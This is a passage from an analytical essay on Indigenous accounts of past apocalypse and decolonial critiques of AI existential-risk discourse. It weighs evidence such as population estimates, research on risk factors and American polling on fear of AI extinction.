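- Henry Dobyns took the lowest population on record in each region and multiplied it by 20 or 25. In 1966 he published a range of about 90 to 112 million. Multiplying by 20 assumes that the population had fallen by 95 percent, so this method cannot also show that it did.
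- Alexander Koch and colleagues pooled 119 published regional estimates in 2019. They got 60.5 million, with a middle range of 45 to 78 million, and concluded that about 90 percent of these people were gone a century later.

Davis and Todd use figures from the geographers Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin, who put the population of the Americas at 54 to 61 million in 1492 and 6 million in 1650, a fall of 89 to 90 percent. These figures agree with Koch's, but Lewis and Maslin also worked on that study, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. e-flux's *Look Above, the Sky is Falling* repeats a 95 percent figure, which is at the high end of estimates.

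The estimated size of the fall depends heavily on the starting population. If 6 million people were left in 1650, Kroeber's total implies a loss of 29 percent and Dobyns's a loss of 93 to 95 percent. A 29 percent loss is hard to reconcile with evidence from places with better records. Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah used Spanish tribute lists to estimate that central Mexico's Indigenous population fell from about 2.65 million in 1568 to 1.1 million in 1605. That is a loss of nearly 60 percent in 37 years, and that period began almost half a century after the first smallpox epidemic there.

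Antarctic ice also shows that carbon dioxide in the air fell by 7 to 10 parts per million, reaching a low around 1610. Lewis and Maslin attribute this to forests growing back on the fields of people who had died. Koch and colleagues think that regrowth in the Americas and other changes in how land stored carbon explain about half to two-thirds of the fall.

A loss of around 50 million people would be about a tenth of the world's population at the time. Diseases new to the Americas, such as smallpox and measles, probably killed most of them. War, slavery, forced labour and hunger killed others directly and made the diseases deadlier. Some of these epidemics would have followed even a peaceful first contact, which affects how much of the loss to blame on the colonizers but doesn't make the survivors' loss any smaller.

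### Can a world end while its people survive?

The argument that these writers share has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A people's world can end even though some of the people survive.
2. This happened to many Indigenous peoples.
3. Their losses continue.
4. People who describe catastrophe as future and unprecedented leave these losses out.
5. So such descriptions erase Indigenous peoples.

Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people in Montana, gave a clear example of the first premise. He told his biographer about his life up to the disappearance of the buffalo and the move to a reservation in the 1880s, then said, "After this nothing happened." He lived for decades afterwards and was active in politics. The philosopher Jonathan Lear thinks he meant that the acts that had made up a Crow life were no longer possible. A warrior could still carry the stick that used to mark a boundary in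 battle, but with no battles to fight or hunting grounds to defend, planting it would no longer have counted as brave.

*Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), by the philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro, distinguishes this from extinction. If humanity died out and the planet remained, there would be a "world without us". People who outlived the world that had made sense of their lives, as the Crow did, would be an "us without world".

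The anthropologist Matthew Carey, in *What is the plural of Apocalypse?*, argues against sharply separating the end of a world from the end of *the* world, because for the people losing their world it is always both. This describes well what it is like to live through such a loss, but it doesn't make the events equally bad. The Crow and the Potawatomi still have governments, ceremonies and children to teach. After human extinction nobody could rebuild, remember or demand land back, and every Indigenous world that has survived would end too.

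Unlike human extinction, which would benefit no one, colonization benefited the people who took the land. An Indigenous writer may therefore care less about which loss is larger than about who caused them, since descendants of the people responsible can still return land or change laws.

Some peoples came closer to extinction than the phrase "survived the apocalypse" suggests. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro's essay appeared with an eighteenth-century drawing of two masked Jurupixuna, members of an Amazonian people that no longer exists. Any descendants they have do not live as Jurupixuna. Writers from surviving peoples can describe their recovery, but no Jurupixuna remain to give their own account.

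### When it ended, and what continues

The population estimates and the history of forced removals strongly support the second premise, although the writers date the apocalypse differently, partly because colonization reached different places at different times. Davis and Todd start in 1492, Whyte emphasizes nineteenth-century removals, and Gross puts the Anishinaabe apocalypse in the twentieth century. Whyte also writes of repeated apocalypses, and suggests that some may have happened before Europeans came. A people can lose its world through a series of disasters over four centuries, although that is less like a single extinction event than the word "apocalypse" implies.

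The third premise depends partly on what one measures. The population has recovered. In the 2020 census, 9.7 million people in the United States identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another race. But in 2021 Justin Farrell and colleagues found that the total land area of several hundred tribes had shrunk by almost 99 percent from its historical extent. Health is also much worse than average. Life expectancy for American Indians and Alaska Natives was 65.2 years in 2021, about 11 years below that of white Americans, although COVID-19 accounted for part of that gap.

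Farrell and colleagues also found that tribes' current lands have, on average, more extreme heat and less rain than the lands they lost. A past catastrophe can therefore leave people more exposed to later ones.

### Does surviving one catastrophe make another less bad?

Survivors of catastrophe may have useful knowledge. The Menominee of Wisconsin once used a region of about 10 million acres, and the United States confined them to a reservation about a fiftieth the size. They built a timber business that could operate within the reservation, and have cut trees there since the 1850s while keeping the forest diverse. They now advise others on climate change. In the mid-twentieth century, when the US government moved many Indigenous families to cities, some women turned their homes into places where newcomers could find food, a bed and ceremonies.

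But colonization also took away some of the ways people used to cope. Davis and Todd give the example of wild rice, which may move north as the climate warms. People who depend on it could once have followed it, but now their harvesting rights end at the edge of a treaty area or at the Canadian border. The Inuit leader Sheila Watt-Cloutier describes climate change as another rapid assault on people who are only beginning to understand the earlier ones. Leanne Simpson, a Nishnaabeg writer, says her people have always been able to adapt, but their stories can't keep up with the present speed of change.

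Surviving one disaster may make people less afraid of another without making the next one less harmful. If the next disaster were human extinction, that experience would be useful only for preventing it.

Some descriptions of a future catastrophe do acknowledge past ones, contrary to what the fourth premise suggests. Whyte himself credits the literary scholar Janet Fiskio with describing climate change as unprecedented while criticizing apocalyptic stories. Davis and Todd also write that the scale of destruction has grown enormously. In *The Ends of the World* (2017), Danowski and Viveiros de Castro expect the coming environmental disaster to hit the destitute first and then, in one way or another, everybody. A warning about a catastrophe larger than the one that began in 1492 can be accurate, but it erases Indigenous peoples if the speaker implies that nobody has lost a world before, or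 that nothing could be learned from those who have.

### Crisis epistemology

Whyte makes a more practical objection in *Against Crisis Epistemology* (2020). He uses "crisis epistemology" to mean a way of understanding the world in which the present always seems new. People who think this way presume that a crisis is unprecedented, so they believe the past has few lessons for them. They also presume that it is urgent, so they believe they must act fast and can treat harm to others as regrettable but acceptable.

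The presumption of novelty appears in reports that the United States is resettling Indigenous communities for the first time because of rising seas and eroding coasts. Whyte replies that the country has been resettling Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century. Officials who forget this also forget what those peoples learned about keeping communities together and resisting the loss of their land.

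His examples of urgency include The Dalles Dam in Oregon. The United States wanted more electricity during the Cold War, and in the 1950s the dam flooded Celilo Falls, a major Indigenous fishery. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation". In Uganda, a Dutch foundation and the national wildlife authority planted trees on Mount Elgon in the 1990s to offset emissions from Dutch power companies. Victoria Tauli-Corpuz and Aqqaluk Lynge report that the authority violently evicted the Benet people who lived there, and that park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004. The project's coordinators said it had improved local people's lives.

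Whyte also quotes a campaigner from the climate group Extinction Rebellion, who said in 2020: "We don't have time to argue about social justice."

These cases show that people use urgency to excuse harm, though the dangers may still have been real and near. But in some of them, urgency was a poor excuse. The Dalles Dam took about five years to build, and officials spent part of that time negotiating compensation with the tribes, so lack of time cannot explain why the tribes had no power to refuse.

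Whyte's alternative is an "epistemology of coordination", in which people who have built relationships of care, consent and reciprocity can respond to sudden change together without sacrificing one another. He concedes that such relationships take time and that some ecological damage may become irreparable while people build them. That loss is serious, and Indigenous people often bear it. The Yup'ik village of Newtok, Alaska, began planning to move away from an eroding riverbank in 1994. The residents had chosen to go, but the first of them did not move until 2019, largely because no government agency was responsible for relocating them. They needed other people to treat their situation as more urgent.

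Newtok's relocation is still compatible with much of what Whyte wants, because the residents had agreed to move and chose where to go. Consent and speed conflict most when governments seek consent only after a crisis begins.

### Davidson's defence of apocalyptic politics

Davidson, a sociologist, thinks that apocalyptic politics, like war, is always dangerous but sometimes defensible. Nazis and European colonizers both justified mass killing as a step towards a perfect world, and fear of disaster can make people passive or willing to accept repression. Davidson thinks people should judge apocalyptic politics by its goals, its conduct and its causes, which for him include the social position of the people who use it.

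Davidson distinguishes between an "apocalypse from below" and an "apocalypse from above". Oppressed people often can't change their situation through ordinary politics, because the existing order depends on their exclusion. Imagining the end of that order helps them see what holds them back and hope for something else. He cites Nat Turner, whose visions of the end of the world inspired him to lead a revolt of enslaved people in Virginia in 1831. He also describes a W. E. B. Du Bois story in which a comet strikes New York and a Black man can enter places that segregation had closed to him.

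Davidson argues that when powerful people talk this way, they hide how many choices they have. Colonizers claimed that prophecy required them to seize land, though they could have left it alone. He makes the same complaint, more mildly, about white environmentalists in rich countries, who speak for all humanity and can make one response to climate change look like the only one.

One difficulty is that most people are powerful in some ways and not in others. Davidson responds by asking which interests a movement serves, regardless of who belongs to it. He uses the same test to exclude far-right movements that falsely claim to be oppressed.

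Davidson's distinction is useful for judging how a warning works in politics, but not whether the warning is true. He doesn't claim otherwise, and he considers stopping climate change and nuclear war defensible goals. But when a danger requires many countries to act together, powerful groups have fewer choices than he sometimes implies.

### Disagreement among Indigenous writers

Davidson cites Whyte for examples of apocalyptic politics from below, but Whyte is wary of the stories such politics can produce. He objects when sympathetic outsiders portray Indigenous peoples as close to disappearing, or as the last people living in harmony with nature, because this casts the outsiders as rescuers. He also refuses to idealize the past and acknowledges that his own community has been violent.

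In *this place 150 years retold*, the Métis writer Chelsea Vowel accepts that Indigenous peoples have lived in a post-apocalyptic world since Europeans arrived, but she objects to stopping there. Her contribution to a comics anthology about that history is set in 2350 because she wanted to imagine alternatives rather than another ruin. Indigenous Action's *Indigenous Anti-Futurist Manifesto* (2020) takes a darker view of such hopes, rejecting both the colonizers' future and the expectation that Indigenous people should design a replacement. Chipato and Chandler, critics of hopeful futures who work outside Indigenous studies, similarly warn that visions of a world after modernity can bring back modern habits of governing and disciplining people.

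Other Indigenous thinkers do fear a catastrophe for everyone. The Yanomami shaman Davi Kopenawa, from the Brazilian Amazon, warns that the sky may fall, and that white people, who do not yet fear this, may one day fear it as much as his people do. Jeannette Armstrong, a Syilx writer from Canada, says her people's ceremonies remind them every year that humans exist to take care of the land. She says that if humans fail at this, "we won't be here", and she thinks they are already well on the way to failing.

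## Decolonial arguments about AI: existential for whom?

Most Indigenous writing about catastrophe concerns land and climate, but other scholars have made a similar argument about AI. Singh and Vale made it most directly, in a guest essay for the AI Now Institute that cites work up to 2021. They argued that AI already exposes people in the Global South to military, economic and environmental risks of "equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to the superintelligence that philosophers fear. They thought these risks got less attention partly because they are not what the researcher Karin Kuhlemann calls "sexy". Sexy risks are easy to picture, start suddenly, belong to an obvious academic field and involve impressive technology, unlike the slow poisoning of people who take apart old computers.

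### Three examples, several years later

Singh and Vale wrote that partly autonomous weapons are operated mostly by the Global North and kill people in the Global South. Israel's use of AI to choose targets in Gaza is better evidence for this than anything they could cite at the time. Human pilots controlled the drones in the American strikes they mentioned, and their Libyan case involved a Turkish weapon in a civil war. Ukraine and Russia have since used similar weapons on a much larger scale.

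Their economic example was Philippine call centres. They cited a Bloomberg report that companies' use of bots had risen from less than 10 percent of the time before COVID-19 to almost 25 percent by early 2021, and they expected large parts of the population to lose their income. Instead, the Philippine outsourcing industry added about half a million jobs between 2020 and 2024. The forecast may have been early rather than wrong, since hiring at similar firms in India has slowed sharply and AI agents have improved greatly since 2024.

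The environmental example is real, but AI's share of the damage is small so far. The UN's Global E-waste Monitor counted 62 million tonnes of discarded electronics in 2022, of which about 3.3 million tonnes went from rich countries to poorer ones without proper controls. Peng Wang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that generative AI could add between 1.2 and 5 million tonnes over the decade to 2030. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of the electronic waste the world is likely to produce in that time. Since January 2025, an international treaty, the Basel Convention, has required the importing country's consent for all shipments of electronic waste, although smugglers evade this rule.

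Extinction would affect far more people than any of these harms. Blaming AI for all of the more than 70,000 deaths in Gaza would be a large overstatement, but even then extinction would kill about 117,000 times as many people. Expected deaths would be equal if the chance of extinction were about 1 in 117,000, and most people who worry about extinction think the chance is far higher.

The comparison changes when deaths are measured as a share of a community's population. Gaza had about 2.2 million people before the war and lost roughly 3 percent of them. The same loss worldwide would be about 260 million deaths. "Equivalent moral significance" is also easier to defend than "equivalent magnitude", because people may have a stronger duty to stop harming someone now than to reduce a danger that might never occur.

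### Superintelligence at the cost of mass misery

Singh and Vale's most original argument uses Bostrom's own categories. Bostrom counts four kinds of outcome as existential catastrophes, including extinction and "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches technological maturity (close to the greatest possible productivity and control over nature) but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale propose that flawed realization should include a future in which humanity avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a benevolent one, but causes ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable people in the process.

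Whether the exclusion that Lechuga López and Lara fear fits Bostrom's definition depends on how long the misery lasts. If most people in the Global South were permanently poor and powerless, most of humanity would be living in a dystopia even if everyone else flourished, and the definition would plainly apply. Permanent exclusion could lead to such a world. But if the misery ended after a generation, it would be a terrible injustice that later people could partly repair. Bostrom's word "irremediably" excludes that case, however many people had suffered.

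Singh and Vale also say that Bostrom fears losing only the ability to keep accumulating capital. This is unfair to him, because his main concern is the people who would never live.

### Testing grounds and meeting rooms

Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac of DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, and Marie-Therese Png of Oxford made a more general argument in *Decolonial AI* (2020). They start from "coloniality", the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule, and look for these patterns in three kinds of present harm. Algorithmic oppression is unjust treatment by automated decisions. Algorithmic exploitation includes badly paid data work and "ethics dumping", in which companies test products in countries whose laws are too weak to stop them. Algorithmic dispossession happens when rules concentrate power or assets in a few hands. For example, India, Indonesia and South Africa refused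 to sign a 2019 G20 declaration on data flows because they thought it ignored their interests.

Their main example of ethics dumping is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, which they say tried out its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election before using them in the United States and Britain. The Kenyan election cannot have come first, because the US election and the Brexit referendum both took place in 2016. Despite this error, they raise a fair question about why the company's conduct became an international scandal only once it affected Western democracies.

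Mohamed and colleagues discuss the Asilomar principles, a 2017 set of guidelines that covered autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. They call both issues critical but criticize the guidelines for not recognizing that people in conflict zones in developing countries face such dangers first. They also warn that dividing the world into North and South, or powerful and oppressed, can oversimplify people's lives.

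Nina Sangma, a Garo from Northeast India who works for the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact, has attended international meetings on AI governance. She writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Indigenous Peoples' Realities* that the few people there who represent Indigenous perspectives often leave feeling "patted on the head" by industry leaders. Her main fear is surveillance. Indian law gives the army sweeping powers in "disturbed areas", many of which are Indigenous lands, and the state of Manipur has used drones and facial recognition during ethnic violence. In the Philippines, officials label Indigenous activists as communists. In December 2020, gunmen there killed nine Indigenous leaders who had opposed a dam.

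Those killings were carried out without AI, so they show what a government or its allies may do to people it calls enemies, but not what the software adds. Sangma worries that AI will make such people easier to find. She also calls the fears behind the 2023 extinction statement "well founded" and warns that AI may outsmart people out of existence if they are not vigilant.

Nancy Jecker and four other ethicists, including Atuire, take a similar position in their blog post *Beyond the robot apocalypse*. They argue that talk of human annihilation makes bias and lost privacy look trivial, and they call for "AI justice" as well as AI safety. The post is sharper than the paper it summarizes, *AI and the falling sky* (2024), which ends by recommending a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside other problems.

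### What Indigenous technologists are building

Many Indigenous researchers who agree with much of this criticism are building AI themselves. *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* (Sapignoli and Hudson, 2026) describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that has more than 1,000 hours of recordings of native speakers. Te Hiku asked the public to read phrases aloud, and in ten days 2,500 people recorded more than 200,000 of them, or about 300 hours of speech. It used the data to train speech recognition for the Māori language, under a licence that requires users of the data to benefit Māori communities.

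For some peoples, AI's most direct effect may be to endanger their language or help save it. In *AI: A New (R)Evolution or the New Colonizer for Indigenous Peoples?*, published by the Stanford Humanities Center, the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga notes a prediction that at least half the world's languages could face extinction by the end of the century. He asks whether AI will speed this up. Losing a language threatens a people's way of life even if all its speakers' descendants survive.

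Whaanga is also one of the leaders of Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme on AI based on Indigenous knowledge. In *Abundant intelligences*, Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024) argue that AI researchers wrongly treat intelligence as a property of a single mind pursuing goals, when it depends on relationships with other people and with the land. They think refusing to engage with AI would leave more power with the people who already have it. Ashley Cordes similarly regards each new technology as a chance to reassess what colonialism left behind (The Tyee, 2025).

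These projects have limits. Te Taka Keegan, who led the creation of Google's Māori interface, thinks building a large Māori model from scratch would cost too much, so his team adapts existing models, which still belong to someone else. Keolu Fox, a Native Hawaiian geneticist, wants to reduce this dependence with small, renewable-powered data centres on tribal land, but this is still a proposal.

### How present harms could feed a catastrophe

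Present harm and catastrophe, discussed so far as rivals for attention, may also be connected. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) suggested that the first can lead to the second. They proposed that existing AI is an existential risk factor, meaning something that would not destroy humanity's future by itself but makes such a disaster more likely or harder to handle. The usual example is a war between great powers. In the case of AI, police surveillance could help a repressive government become permanent, and an AI arms race could distract countries from other dangers.

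One of their causal chains begins with social media:

1. A company trains a system to choose the posts that keep people on its site longest.
2. Angry and alarming posts do this well, so misleading ones spread.
3. Some people who see them lose trust in health officials and refuse vaccines.
4. When a pandemic comes, more people catch the disease and die.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Smitha Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed did. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed around the 2020 US election, the users saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and their political attitudes hardly changed.

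The last two steps are better supported. Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccine-sceptical posts lowered American Facebook users' intention to get vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points. Most of the effect came from misleading posts that fact-checkers had not flagged, because far more people saw them than saw the flagged posts. KFF, a health research organization, estimated that vaccination could have prevented about 234,000 US deaths from COVID-19 between June 2021 and March 2022. Only some of those deaths can be attributed to this chain, because most people who refused a vaccine had reasons other than what an algorithm showed them.

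A drop of 2.3 points sounds too small to matter in a global disaster, but sometimes it would. If each infected person would infect R₀ others in a population with no immunity, then with a vaccine

new infections per case = R₀ × (1 − share vaccinated × effectiveness against spread)

Suppose R₀ is 3 and the vaccine blocks 90 percent of transmission. If 75 percent of people are vaccinated, each case causes 0.98 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. If vaccination falls by 2.3 points to 72.7 percent, each case causes 1.04 new ones, and the outbreak grows. The same drop from 85 percent would leave the number of new infections per case well below 1. A small harm can therefore have a large effect when a society is already near a threshold. A growing outbreak could also reach countries where few people use the site, and poorer people there would have less protection against it.

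Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their view a hypothesis, and this chain ends well before extinction. Kasirzadeh (2024) extends the idea in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A "decisive" risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that destroys humanity or permanently limits its future. An "accumulative" risk is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

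She illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made people distrust almost everything, and governments watch their citizens constantly. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. A world with fewer of these problems might have survived the blackout, but in the story markets crash, people no longer believe official instructions, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

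Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that today's world is so connected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could become global but not why it would be permanent, and most economies recovered from COVID-19 within a few years. Her scenario also relies on a huge cyberattack, so it doesn't consist only of present harms.

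The accumulative view supports watching for both kinds of danger. Kasirzadeh suggests strict international controls on the most advanced AI, together with a network of regulators who track smaller harms in each sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do with risks to banks.

But it covers some present harms much better than others. Mass unemployment could weaken a whole society, while Robert Williams's wrongful arrest in Detroit probably made no difference to humanity's chance of survival. If present harms mattered only as steps towards a disaster for everyone, his arrest would hardly matter. Whittaker objected to this ranking, and her complaint needs a separate answer, which is that the arrest was wrong because of what it did to Williams and his family.

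### The dispute over the word "existential"

Critics of Singh and Vale's kind of argument can object that "existential" changes its meaning halfway through:

1. Existential risks deserve the highest priority.
2. AI already poses an existential risk to some communities.
3. So AI's harms to those communities deserve the highest priority.

People usually accept the first statement because they are thinking of everyone dying and the loss of all future generations. The second statement is about a threat to one community, so the conclusion follows only if the reasons for the first also apply to the second.

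In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find loose wording on both sides. Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence, while the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of extinction, seems to use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as synonyms. Swoboda and colleagues propose keeping "existential risk" mainly for extinction.

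Decolonial critics reply that somebody chose the narrow meaning, and that the choice reflects whose survival they had in mind. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks supports the claim that the meaning was chosen. He sorted risks by how widely they spread and whether people could survive them. He classed genocide as "local" and "terminal", and used "existential" for risks that were "global" and "terminal". He also wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, history's worst disasters were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His list of these disasters included smallpox, which helped to kill most of the people of the Americas.

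The second half is harder to establish. Bostrom's categories depend on how many people a disaster affects, so the destruction of Switzerland would also count as local. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) try to show a bias in another way. They draw on the Jamaican philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were humanity itself. They expected AI safety researchers to do the same, and used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Only 11 percent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent of papers on AI ethics.

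They acknowledge that their definitions partly explain this result, because they usually classed work on social bias as ethics. They therefore also checked how papers described racial harm, regardless of category, and found safety language in only 3 of 254 papers about race. This is good evidence that the two fields have separated, but weaker evidence about whose lives safety researchers value, since a method that stops an AI from helping to build a virus would protect Black people without naming them. Only 28 of the safety papers were about dangerous capabilities, deception, control or biological risk, so most did not study catastrophe directly.

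Narrowing "existential" to extinction would also exclude a permanent dystopia by definition, and with it Singh and Vale's argument about flawed realization, before anyone had considered whether such a future was likely. It would be clearer to say whose existence a danger threatens. International law already treats destroying a people as a distinct wrong, whatever the number of dead, so a threat to one people's survival can be extremely serious without threatening the species.

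### Replacing the concern or widening it

A critic who wants to replace concern about catastrophe has to show that the danger is negligible, or that work on it does more harm than good. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) attempts the first, calling existential risk "speculative ideology" because neither self-improving AI nor AI that strategically pursues its own goals had appeared after 60 years. The AI-assisted research and the swarm attack that alarmed Amodei in 2026 have made this argument outdated.

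Those who claim that such work does harm usually argue that it distracts from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the boom in AI investment, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. (One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.) Silva and Oduro's counts don't suggest that safety research has crowded out ethics research overall. Safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of papers between 2020 and 2025, but the number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213. Ethics did lose ground at the machine learning and language conferences, and nobody knows how much it would have grown without competition from safety research.

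Widening concern about catastrophic risk to include present harms is much easier to justify than replacing it. It requires only that present harms are serious, that some of them make a catastrophe more likely, and that the people who suffer them should help decide what to do. Mohamed and colleagues, Sangma, and Jecker and colleagues all leave room for concern about catastrophic risk. Singh and Vale come closest to replacing it when they say that present risks to the Global South "merit greater concern", but their point about flawed realization makes sense only if humanity's long-term future matters.

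If people who work on catastrophic risk claim to protect humanity, they too should show that their safeguards work in Yoruba as well as in English, and that they avoid what Whyte calls crisis epistemology, in which people use urgency to excuse harm to others. AI companies' safety frameworks set out which dangers require the companies to act. Silva and Oduro report that most of these frameworks cover weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but don't require action on discrimination. The frameworks from NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions.

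Even people who want to address both present AI harms and catastrophic AI risk will face conflicts between the two. An AI company could reduce the risk of a biological attack by monitoring conversations and reporting suspicious users to the authorities. In Manipur or the Philippines, those reports might go to officials who already treat Indigenous activists as terrorists.

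## Who worries about catastrophic AI risk

Third, the critics claim that catastrophic risk gets attention because it frightens the privileged. "The privileged" could mean better-off members of the public, the people who study the risk, or the people who fund that work and set policy. American polls contradict the claim about better-off members of the public. The other two groups are better off than most people, but that alone does not explain why they worry.

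### American opinion by race, income, education and sex

In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The table combines "very" with "somewhat" concerned, and "not very" with "not at all". YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole sample. Each group's margin is an estimate based on the group's size and YouGov's weighting.

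| Group (sample) | Very concerned | Concerned overall | Not concerned | Not sure | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (1,098) | 18% | 45% | 38% | 18% | ±4 |
| Men (533) | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% | ±5 |
| Women (565) | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% | ±5 |
| White (722) | 14% | 43% | 41% | 16% | ±5 |
| Black (141) | 25% | 45% | 32% | 22% | ±11 |
| Hispanic (156) | 27% | 47% | 28% | 26% | ±10 |
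| No degree (711) | 20% | 46% | 32% | 22% | ±5 |
| College degree (387) | 14% | 43% | 48% | 10% | ±6 |
| Income under $50,000 (410) | 22% | 49% | 32% | 20% | ±6 |
| $50,000–100,000 (305) | 14% | 44% | 42% | 14% | ±7 |
| Over $100,000 (254) | 15% | 43% | 46% | 11% | ±8 |

Fear of extinction was slightly less common among white people, graduates and high earners than among others, though these differences are within the margin of error. These results do not support the view that it is mainly a fear of the privileged. There was a clearer gap in the share of people who were not concerned, which was almost half of graduates and about a third of non-graduates. Non-graduates were also twice as likely to be unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 59 percent of non-graduates and 47 percent of graduates were concerned.

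The racial gap in strong concern is less certain than it looks because the Black and Hispanic samples are small and YouGov recruits from people who sign up for online surveys, some of whom click answers carelessly. In a 2022 opt-in survey by Pew, about a quarter of respondents who identified as Hispanic said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults, again with a margin of error of 3.8 points, to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. AI was chosen by 16 percent, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war and 34 percent for climate change. This time, high earners chose AI more often than low earners (21 versus 15 percent), but the difference could be due to chance. White people (16 percent), Black people (17 percent), men (16 percent) and women (17 percent) chose AI at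 almost the same rate.

Poorer Americans' fear of extinction may be part of a broader distrust of AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) surveyed 1,562 adults by telephone, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Among people with household incomes under $50,000, 59 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 60 percent of those with incomes over $200,000 expected more good than harm. Women were also more pessimistic than men, and people without degrees were more pessimistic than graduates.

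Other recent polls add little on this point. AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 84 percent of 1,007 likely voters agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it (margin of error 4.2 points). But the statement combined two claims, and the institute, which campaigns on AI risk, broke down the answers only by party. CBS News (2026) broke down answers from 2,064 adults by race and sex (margin of error 2.7 points), but it asked about jobs and companies' motives, not extinction. In that poll, 69 percent of White people and 54 percent of Black people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

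None of these polls can test Whittaker's claim about men with millions of dollars. A sample of a thousand Americans contains hardly any very rich people, and a household with an income of $100,000 is not part of the elite she had in mind.

### Widespread concern, low priority

YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans at least somewhat concerned about AI causing human extinction rose from 37 percent in March 2025 to 43 percent in June. In another poll in September 2026, after the warnings from Coxon and others, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026).

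Few people treat the danger as urgent, though. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument conducted in late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, so only about 2 percent thought it likely and named AI. Voters who expected extinction were therefore only slightly more likely than other voters to name AI (about 7 percent compared with roughly 5 percent).

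More people worry about present and near-term AI harms than about extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63 percent were very concerned about deepfakes, 45 percent about lost jobs and 37 percent about AI reinforcing social biases, compared with 18 percent for extinction. White people were about as likely to be very concerned about bias (37 percent) as Black people (34 percent), even though the documented harms fall more heavily on Black people.

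*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that hearing about jobs, relationships and mental health raises concern about AI more than hearing about extinction does. It suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily connect human extinction with their own lives.

### The extinction statement at Harvard

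Two surveys used the exact wording of the 2023 statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report that 70 percent of 1,001 US voters agreed with it in a July 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI*, found that about 40 percent agreed when they surveyed students in spring 2024 at Harvard, one of the world's most privileged universities.

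The gap is large, but privilege is not the only difference between the surveys. The Harvard students were younger, answered nine months later and could choose "neutral". Hirabayashi and colleagues invited every undergraduate but could use only 273 responses. Computer science students were over-represented, and students who had taken a class on AI were more likely to agree, so the figure for all undergraduates may be below 40 percent.

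When Harvard students were asked an open question about their biggest concerns, 44 mentioned job losses, 11 inequality, 9 extinction and 3 bias. Much like other people, these privileged students were thinking mainly about work.

How an audience forms can affect its level of agreement more than its social class does. Kestin and Soares also surveyed people at a March 2026 Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Of the 89 who completed surveys before and after he spoke, 93 percent already agreed with the statement beforehand. Someone who met people worried about extinction only at events like this could easily conclude that the worry is confined to educated people in rich cities.

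### Rich and poor countries

Comparisons between countries fit the critics' claim better. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, with 28,333 interviews outside the United States. Half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 19 percent of Indians. But income alone does not explain the pattern, since the figure was 48 percent in Brazil and 16 percent in South Korea.

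Pew's survey measures how people feel about AI in general, not how much they fear catastrophe, because it asked about the growing use of AI in daily life. A person worried about cheating at school would count as concerned, while one who feared extinction but enjoyed using a chatbot might not.

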